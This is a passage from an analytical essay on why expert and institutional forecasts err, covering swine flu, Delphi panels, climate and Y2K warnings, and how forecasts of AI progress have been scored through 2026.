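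In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that experts put numbers on their judgements. If two experts give different numbers, each has to explain why, which reveals their assumptions. Many of the doctors involved thought this unprofessional, and Sencer was proud of having refused to give a number. If officials can't get a number, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest they ask what evidence would change the plan, by when, and what the new plan would be. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine committee, had similarly asked on 10 March at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

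Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject people. Manufacturers had to order eggs for growing the vaccine within about two weeks, but injections had no such deadline. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak of a stated size before injecting anyone.

The CDC's staff had a serious argument against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in that time. Officials in some sceptical states later claimed that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak, but in a pandemic many people could have caught influenza during those two months. The case for giving probabilities is stronger than the case for waiting, because giving them would have had no downside and would have helped officials decide whether to wait.

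### False alarms and sound warnings

Mathews's note was a false alarm, which is how people often remember the whole swine flu episode. He wrote that the virus would kill a million people, and it didn't. But an expert who put the chance of a pandemic at 10% was not shown to be wrong when none came, because at those odds no pandemic should occur about nine times out of ten.

We can't tell from one quiet winter whether a 10% warning was sound or exaggerated. Finding out takes many warnings and a check of their calibration. By the 3/n rule, if a health agency issued 30 separate warnings at 10% and nothing happened, its figures would almost certainly be too high. For warnings at 2%, it would take 150. Few agencies will issue that many, so outsiders must also judge a warning by the evidence available when the experts gave it, and by whether they changed it as new evidence came in.

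Suppose the experts had said in March that there was a 10% chance of a coming pandemic, and that such a pandemic would have an 80% chance of appearing somewhere in the world by August. With no other outbreak by August, the probability would have fallen to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. The government could then have kept the vaccine in storage without admitting that the original warning was a mistake. But President Ford's advisers still told him only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. That had also been true in March, so he had no grounds for changing course.

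## Why panels and agencies err in particular directions

The IEA's projections of new solar power were too low year after year, and the EIA's projections of coal-fired electricity were too high 98% of the time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many forecasts, so errors this one-sided usually have a cause. A reader who knows the cause can guess which way a new forecast is likely to be wrong.

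### Specialists and their own fields

The people who know most about a technology usually work on it. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied how this affects their forecasts, using Germany's 1993 and Austria's 1998 technology Delphi surveys. The higher respondents rated their own knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated themselves highest, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government.

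Tichy attributes the bias to experts' personal involvement in their subject and to their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and spread it. The bias was greatest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This pattern seems to favour the second cause, because the remaining obstacles to a fairly ordinary innovation are mostly customers, rules and rival products, which an engineer may know little about.

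The Austrian survey was only four years old when Tichy wrote, so few of its forecasts had reached their target dates. "Optimism" here mostly means that experts gave more hopeful answers than less expert respondents, who may have been too pessimistic. The Japanese forecast that livestock would be cloned in 2015 was made shortly before Dolly was born, and it would have been more accurate if the best-informed people had dominated it.

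Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, seem to contradict Tichy. They analysed Japan's 1992 survey and concluded that expert-only groups would make it more reliable. But they too wrote long before most of the forecast dates, and a reliable group can still be biased. Suppose a new battery reaches the market in 2015. Four specialists had forecast 2008, 2009, 2009 and 2010, and four other engineers had forecast 2005, 2012, 2018 and 2030. The specialists agreed more closely, but their median forecast was six years early, while the other engineers' median was correct.

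Tichy recommends panels that mix experts of different grades and employers. Mixing them may do little harm to the forecasts. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reviewed studies that compared experts with other people and found little difference in all but one of them. In one case, 58 senior scientists and science administrators had answered questions about technology's effect on American values, and a researcher put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students. The answers did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that students can forecast engineering, because nobody is much of an expert on future values, and two groups can agree and both be wrong.

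The exception was a study of health planning, in which experts produced better plans than consumers. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable. A panel of specialists may therefore be too optimistic about the developments it favours and too quick to dismiss others.

### Pressure to agree

In *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, Sackman (1974) attacked the Delphi method, which began at RAND. After looking at about 150 Delphi studies, Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using the method in its usual form until somebody had shown that it worked.

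One of Sackman's main complaints was that Delphi manufactures agreement. In the second round, respondents see the group's median, which they can easily take for the right answer. Those far from it may have to justify their answers in writing, and holding out risks another tedious round for everybody. Sackman compared this with a psychology experiment from the 1930s, in which people in a dark room judged how far a point of light had moved. The light only appeared to move. People's estimates differed when they were alone but soon converged when they heard one another's.

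An experiment by the RAND researcher Norman Dalkey supports the comparison. Showing people only the group's median produced as much agreement as also showing them the reasons behind the answers, so they were probably responding to the number. In a 1936 study, people forecast the American Communist Party's membership for the following year. The latest true figure was 35,100. When the experimenter gave them figures five times too high, their forecasts clustered around those figures.

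Agreement of this kind pulls forecasts towards the first-round median, whatever bias that has, and removes the unusual answers that might have warned a reader. It doesn't make forecasts systematically early or late. The first answers may also be hasty. Sackman took part in a Delphi survey for Bell Canada and got through its 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each. The organisers had told respondents to expect it to take about that long.

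Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based on misconceptions, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to replies. The futurist Joseph Coates argued there that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi collects judgement on problems too complex for measurement and should not have to meet the standards of a psychological test. According to O'Brien, another critic objected that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. Sackman had conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven".

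Coates's defence of Delphi works for a survey that only explores a subject, but not when a ministry plans around the median date, because the ministry is then treating that date as a measurement. A better defence is that other methods may be worse. People in meetings also feel pressure to conform, and OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, cites research on how group discussion affects optimism about finishing times. Sackman himself found the evidence comparing Delphi with meetings inconclusive.

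Klaus Brockhoff's experiment with banking staff, published in Linstone and Turoff's collection *The Delphi Method* (1975), is more direct evidence. The spread of answers almost always shrank between the first round and the fifth, but the groups had usually reached their best results by the third, and further rounds could make them worse. The groups were small, and Brockhoff tested only short-range forecasts and factual questions, so the best number of rounds may differ elsewhere. Still, an organiser who continues until opinions stop changing may gain agreement but lose accuracy. The pressure to converge also varies, and respondents to Japan's 2014 survey mostly kept the dates they first gave.

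### Old assumptions

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher reviewed American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy depended more on its core assumptions than on the sophistication of its method. He used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping a core assumption after evidence contradicts it.

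Assumption drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions, is easy to see only afterwards, and forecasters fall into it for understandable reasons. An energy analyst takes population figures from a demographer and may not notice when they go out of date. A large model takes years to build, and changing its inputs makes each edition harder to compare with the last. Analysts may also wait to be sure that a change will last. This is often wise, since someone who revised a long-range forecast after every unusual year would do worse.

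The direction of the error depends on what happened before. American demographers assumed during the baby boom that the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, and projected too few people. They then assumed in the 1960s that the boom's high rates would continue, and projected too many. Most energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 overstated how much the United States would use in 2000, because demand had always grown quickly and forecasters did not foresee how much more efficiently people would use energy after the oil embargoes. Wagenvoort (2026) observes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that more recent energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. The IEA's projections that solar additions would stay flat are the clearest example.

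Economic forecasts give a rough measure of how much assumptions affect accuracy. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019), in *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, compared forecasts of German economic output with the assumptions behind them. More than 75% of the squared errors in the forecasts moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. But when they set the assumption errors to zero, the typical forecast error fell only from 1.52% to 1.13%, a cut of about 45% in the average squared error. The two figures need not conflict, since an unexpected recession would upset both the forecast and its assumptions. On this evidence, correct assumptions would remove roughly half of the squared error, at least for forecasts one or two years ahead.

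Over longer periods, assuming steady growth can bias all forecasters in the same direction. According to the IMF, ten-year forecasts of world economic growth were too high for nearly every year from 2008 to 2018. The financial crisis explains part of this, but ageing populations and slower productivity growth had been lowering the world's potential growth for years. Climate research has a similar problem with population. AEI's *take the under*, an article from an American think tank, criticises researchers for still using a scenario with almost 13 billion people in 2100. It calculates that newer population and growth figures could lower projected warming by up to half a degree.

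### What sponsors want

Sponsors of assessments often want a particular answer. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes how the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested three explanations for bad forecasts about transport projects: planners have poor data and methods, they are honestly overoptimistic, or they deliberately skew the figures to get a project approved.

In their best-known study, Flyvbjerg's group found that planners had underestimated the cost of about nine in ten of 258 projects, and that the estimates had not improved in 70 years. If poor data and methods were the cause, the errors should have gone in both directions and shrunk as methods improved. Honest optimists should also have learned from decades of overruns. Flyvbjerg therefore blamed deliberate misrepresentation for much of the error.

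But selection can produce the same pattern without dishonesty. Suppose two railway lines would each cost $100 million. Planners estimate $80 million for one and $120 million for the other, so their estimates are right on average. The government approves the line that looks cheaper, and it runs 25% over budget. Nobody builds the other line, so its overestimate never enters the record. The same thing happens when a funder compares proposals for new technologies and picks the one with the most impressive forecast.

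A sponsor whose budget depends on a threat pushes estimates of the threat up, while one that would have to pay for protection against it has an interest in lower estimates. In the late 1950s, the American armed services disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave much higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25.

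### Neutrality through vagueness

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) stayed neutral to survive. An expert office that works for a president does well by supporting the president's policies. OTA worked for congressional committees led by rival politicians, so a firm position on a disputed question would have made enemies among the people who controlled its budget. In the 1970s, some members of Congress had already suspected the agency of serving Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chairman of its board.

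Bimber was studying politics and did not score OTA's forecasts, but the incentive he described helps explain why so many of them are hard to check. For example, OTA forecast that office automation would make jobs more interesting or duller depending on managers, and no party in Congress could object to that. Such vagueness does not bias forecasts in a particular direction, but it lets readers find in a report whatever they already believed.

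OTA sometimes took firm positions despite its neutrality. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Carter judged a perfect or near-perfect defence too unlikely to be the basis for public expectations or national policy. When the Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, OTA asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it. No country has built such a defence since. OTA could defend a firm answer with calculations because the question was mainly about physics and engineering. It could not do this for questions about work or politics, which may be why its language there was looser.

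### Restraint about alarming claims

Scientific panels may also play down danger because of scientists' professional norms. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists value restraint and calm, and therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one, a tendency it calls "erring on the side of least drama".

Their best example is sea level. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Before the panel's 2007 report, satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The panel still assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would not speed up, and said so, which gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It could have used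 the models with a warning, given rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented its range as a probable minimum. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

A panel that leaves out an effect until the evidence is strong, even out of caution, is in practice estimating that effect at zero. Suppose a panel privately thinks there is a 60% chance that faster ice flow will add 30 centimetres to sea level. If it includes only effects of which it is 95% sure, it will leave this one out, and its central estimate will be 18 centimetres lower than its own beliefs imply.

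Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on official assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that climate scientists' best guesses were often more severe than the figures in the reports. The interviewees had reason to be careful. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. NASA's spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. An Arctic hole comparable to some of the Antarctic ones did appear in 2011.

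A rival explanation is that scientists feared political attacks. Brysse and colleagues accept that such attacks played a part, but point out that the IPCC draws on scientists from around the world and that its underestimates began before the worst of the attacks. They add that geologists were similarly reluctant to believe that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry was pressing them to doubt it. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because scientists should be slow to accept any surprising new theory.

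The evidence for restraint is also uneven. It is good for forecasts of ice and sea level, where the outcome is dramatic and the models are poor, but there is little for forecasts of temperature. The temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were too high about as often as they were too low. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and the studies that Brysse and colleagues cite share much of their data.

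### Reports that nobody checks

Few institutions gain much money or praise from checking their old reports, even when the reports score well. A bad score may damage the agency, and the people who wrote the report have usually moved on. Sackman thought Delphi made this worse because nobody is responsible for the result. The organiser has only reported what the experts said, the experts are anonymous, and the client has only followed the best advice available.

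The lack of feedback lets other biases last, though it does not itself push forecasts in one direction. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a blog post, contrasts technology forecasters, who may wait 5 to 30 years to see whether they were right, with weather forecasters, who find out every week and are unusually accurate. In a 30-year career, someone who forecasts rain daily gets about 11,000 results, while someone who forecasts technology 20 years ahead gets results only for forecasts made in the first ten years.

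Lack of feedback may make experts overconfident, but this is less certain. The IPCC's *Working Group II* report on the effects of climate change says that people are commonly found to be right less often than their stated confidence implies. But it adds that some psychologists attribute this finding to artificial tasks and unrepresentative questions, and think people judge well in familiar surroundings. Even if these psychologists are right, experts forecasting the technology of 2050 are not in familiar surroundings.

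To correct a bias, an agency has to check its past forecasts, work out why they were wrong, and be free to change the assumption responsible. The EIA's reviews can reveal the bias that comes from assuming current laws will continue, but its analysts can't remove that bias while they have to use the assumption in the main projection.

### Promises that become targets

Forecasts also influence the people who develop a technology. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a field that emerged in the 1990s, study how this happens. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described a cycle in which promises turn into requirements. Scientists promise a result to attract money, and a government accepts the promise and writes it into a research programme. The scientists must then deliver the result, and other countries start similar programmes for fear of falling behind.

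Sometimes the promise comes true because people work to fulfil it. By the 1990s the semiconductor industry was publishing roadmaps that set out what each supplier had to achieve, and by when, to keep the number of components on a chip doubling. Moore's law was by then partly a plan, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. But a plan can't overcome every obstacle. RAND's experts expected fusion power by 2000, and governments spent heavily on it without getting a power station.

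A promoter can also meet a forecast by choosing how to measure the result. Around 2000, when the United States was starting a large nanotechnology programme, officials at the National Science Foundation predicted that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. A later study, partly funded by the foundation, found that the market had passed $1 trillion in 2013. The study counted the full value of finished products that contained any nanotechnology, so the entire price of a car could be included because of a special coating.

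Better economic analysis might catch some inflated promises. Funk, who scored *Technology Review*'s lists of breakthroughs, has blamed technological hype partly on a lack of such analysis. In a letter to Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (2020), two researchers on financial bubbles replied that ordinary economic analysis helps little when a technology is new and deeply uncertain, and that analysts should study the stories that persuade investors. Both views could be right at different times, since a new technology may have little but a story to examine, while after ten years it has costs and sales that an analyst can check.

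### Certainty at a middle distance

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, compares how confident different groups were in the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems knew their weaknesses and were fairly uncertain. People outside the missile programme, such as supporters of bombers, were also doubtful. Those in between, who were committed to the missiles and relied on the accuracy figures but had not produced them, were the most certain. MacKenzie drew uncertainty as a curve, high at both ends and low in the middle, and called the low part the "certainty trough".

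The Space Shuttle fits the pattern, since NASA's managers were far more confident in it than its engineers were. This matters for official panels because they often recruit senior people, such as programme directors and laboratory heads, who may have done no technical work for years.

MacKenzie based his curve on interviews and history, and he did not measure anyone's certainty on a common scale. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found exceptions among the climate modellers she studied in the 1990s, some of whom were more attached to their models than meteorologists who had not built them. Tichy's results also appear to conflict with MacKenzie's, since the respondents who claimed the most knowledge were the most optimistic. But a research director and a bench chemist may both give themselves the top rating, even though only the chemist produces the data. The organisers of a Delphi survey would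 need to ask respondents what they do, as well as how much they know, to test MacKenzie's idea.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can be right and still look like a false alarm if people act on it. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s engineers and officials warned of failures in banking, electricity and transport. Companies and governments repaired or replaced their systems, at a cost the research firm Gartner put at $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

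Many engineers regard this as a success. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem, has argued that the danger was real and that the repairs averted it. Unrepaired systems did fail. In 1997 a greengrocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which froze when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, England, a computer that miscalculated women's ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.

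Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that Italy, Russia, South Korea and many small businesses spent relatively little on repairs and also had few serious problems. They argue that if the repairs had prevented a disaster, something like one should have happened where people had not made them.

Comparing countries that spent more with countries that spent less is the right test, but other differences between them complicate it. Many of the countries that spent less also relied less on computers. They also benefited from work done elsewhere, because software companies sent corrected versions to customers everywhere, and countries that started late knew which equipment was safe to ignore. Some may have waited for things to break and then fixed them, which costs a shop little but would be dangerous at an air traffic control centre.

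The Y2K dispute is partly about two different forecasts. The first, that unrepaired financial and record-keeping software would produce errors, was right, and repairs explain why few people noticed. The second was that unprepared countries would lose basic services. In late 1999 the US State Department took this seriously enough to let staff leave its embassies in Russia and three neighbouring countries. Basic services continued there, and American repairs can explain only part of that. The warnings were therefore probably sound about software and exaggerated about infrastructure. Nobody can say how much of the money spent on repairs was wasted without knowing what each unrepaired system would have done.

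### Which way each bias pushes

The table sorts these causes by their usual direction. "Overstating change" here includes forecasting a technology too early or exaggerating its benefits or dangers.

| Cause | Usual direction | When it goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' optimism | Overstates change | When the change comes from a rival approach |
| Promises that win funding | Overstates change | Rarely, though money and effort can make the promise come true |
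| Dependence on sponsors | Overstates change if the sponsor gains from it | When the sponsor would have to pay for the consequences |
| Outdated assumptions | Understates breaks with the past | When the past was one of fast growth, as with energy demand |
| Restraint about alarming claims | Understates dangerous change | When officials fear blame for doing nothing, as with swine flu |
| Certainty at a middle distance | Understates the chance of failure | When the people committed to a programme depend on a threat |
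| Warnings that people act on | Makes sound forecasts look overstated | When people act to bring the forecast about |

The table leaves out pressure to agree, vagueness and the lack of checks because they hide or preserve whatever biases a forecast already has, rather than pushing it in a particular direction.

A simple correction works when one bias dominates and there is a long record of past errors. Since 2003 the British Treasury has told departments to raise early cost estimates for public projects by percentages based on past overruns. It could do this because many similar projects had been finished and most had cost more than estimated. But a promoter who knows the percentage can lower the first estimate to offset it.

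Few bodies that assess new technology have such a record, and the same body can err in both directions. The IPCC's 1990 report projected too much warming, while its 2001 report projected too little sea level rise. A correction based on either error would have made the other projection worse.

Biases can also offset one another, so removing one may make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a panel's specialists date a technology's arrival five years too early, and cautious editors then add four years to avoid seeming excitable. The published date is one year too early. If the sponsor replaces the specialists with an unbiased panel but keeps the editors, the next forecast will be four years too late.

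## How forecasts about AI have fared

Early in the history of AI research, two governments commissioned reviews of it, mainly to decide whether to keep funding it. In the United States, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported on machine translation in 1966. It found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

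The report's findings about 1966 held up. Its forecast is harder to grade, because the result depends on what counts as useful. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a computer system to translate Russian, and by the late 1970s Canada was using one for weather bulletins, but good machine translation of ordinary text took several more decades. The report probably contributed to the delay, because American agencies cut their funding for machine translation research afterwards.

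In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who judged that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He largely blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with every step. This was a fair account of the programs of the time. Over the next 25 years, he expected progress in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but thought attempts to join the two in general-purpose robots would fade. By 1998 AI had split into specialities and nobody had built a general-purpose system, though cuts in British funding helped the forecast come true. The survey would have badly misled anyone who took it as describing a permanent limit on what computers could do.

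### The 2022 tournament

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to score, because the organisers usually ask for probabilities or numbers and set a rule for resolving each question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in a subject such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

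The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. The first three are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. MATH has competition mathematics, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
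| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because language models in general improved faster than expected, which raised every score. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about one in 500.

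Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, as Tichy's work on specialists' optimism would suggest. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all the questions in their own fields, the specialists were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. A government that always trusted one group over the other would have gained little accuracy overall.

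Individual forecasters in both groups beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

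Superforecasters had already been too cautious about AI in an earlier contest. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and were still underestimating it in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers were better calibrated. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

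Some forecasting questions are slow to resolve, even when they are written to be scored. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 (62%) had resolved unambiguously, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). The other 42 were not all badly written, since some of the questions looked more than six years ahead.

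### When AI researchers changed their dates

Surveys of AI researchers ask mostly about more distant events. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

The research group AI Impacts has since run a larger series of surveys. Its questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who responded. The surveys ask when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by about 2061 in the 2016 round and by 2060 in the 2022 round. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date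 was 2047, based on answers from 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do all human occupations, and that date moved even further in the same year, from 2164 to 2116. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation, so the two questions should have similar answers, but the answers differ by 69 years. That gap is much larger than the 13-year change in the other forecast, so anyone using these surveys should worry more about the wording of the questions than about the latest change in the dates.

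*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks when well-known individual forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Their dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Japan's forecasts about cancer metastasis, by contrast, only ever moved later.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

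The record is better for one-year forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked 421 people's predictions of results for the end of 2025. These forecasters came mainly through a newsletter and social media. They were far from typical, since most were early in their careers and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Benchmark | Subject | Score at the time | Median forecast | Actual score |
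|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% around the time the survey opened. It had also raised the best SWE-bench score to 72%.

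The forecasters did worse on questions less related to the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. Questions that rely on a company's own ratings can become unanswerable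 in this way, however carefully the organisers word them.

### The grading of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI automates its own research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. They included many numbers so that others could check the story against events. In early 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the measurable parts were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

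The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop them dominating. A plain average of the predictions gives 75% instead of 65%. The result for one important measure, the coding time horizon, depends on which version of the forecast is graded. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calculates this horizon as the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. Progress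 ran at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the model behind the graph. Both scores are useful, as with the climate projections.

Another shortfall came from the forecast's starting point. The group later decided that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. Because the speedup grew from a lower level than the group had assumed, it fell behind schedule.

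By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of this rise came from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where the scenario had done badly, and about computing power in late 2025. The largest error was now about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on a survey measure. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but they concluded that this had probably not happened.

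Kokotajlo and colleagues had called 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a pace below 100% does not by itself show that they were overoptimistic. This defence resembles the IEA's reply that a scenario is not a forecast, but it is easier to accept because Kokotajlo and colleagues also published their median dates.

The group's revisions show how hard it is to correct for an early miss. Its members moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved them earlier again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

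In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027.

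METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast cannot yet be counted as wrong. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts much of METR's evidence but objects that it concerns only the automation of AI research. AI might still need data from other fields before it could match experts in all of them. That seems right, so accurate coding forecasts would not settle whether the later parts of the scenario are correct.

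### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do one task and about a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one. She graded the predictions as of 13 August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

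| Area | Task given about 80% | Task given about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at a newer game: not done |
| Organising events | Children's party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Making games | Simple two-hour game: probably done | Excellent game, ten hours long if text-only: not done |
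| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead. Her separate forecast of METR's time horizon looked too conservative by early March. But if her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, AI would on average succeed at four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. With more than four months left, she counted roughly three successes on the easier tasks and one on the harder ones. Her probabilities may turn out to be quite good, but ten tasks are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

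The prediction about a journal paper also shows why wording matters. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. Cotra first thought this resolved her prediction. Others replied that the prediction was about writing the paper, and that the agents could not explain the results well enough to do that. She had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, and counts the prediction as beaten "in spirit".

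### The year's mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the solution. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for solving each. Several groups had made forecasts about such a result.

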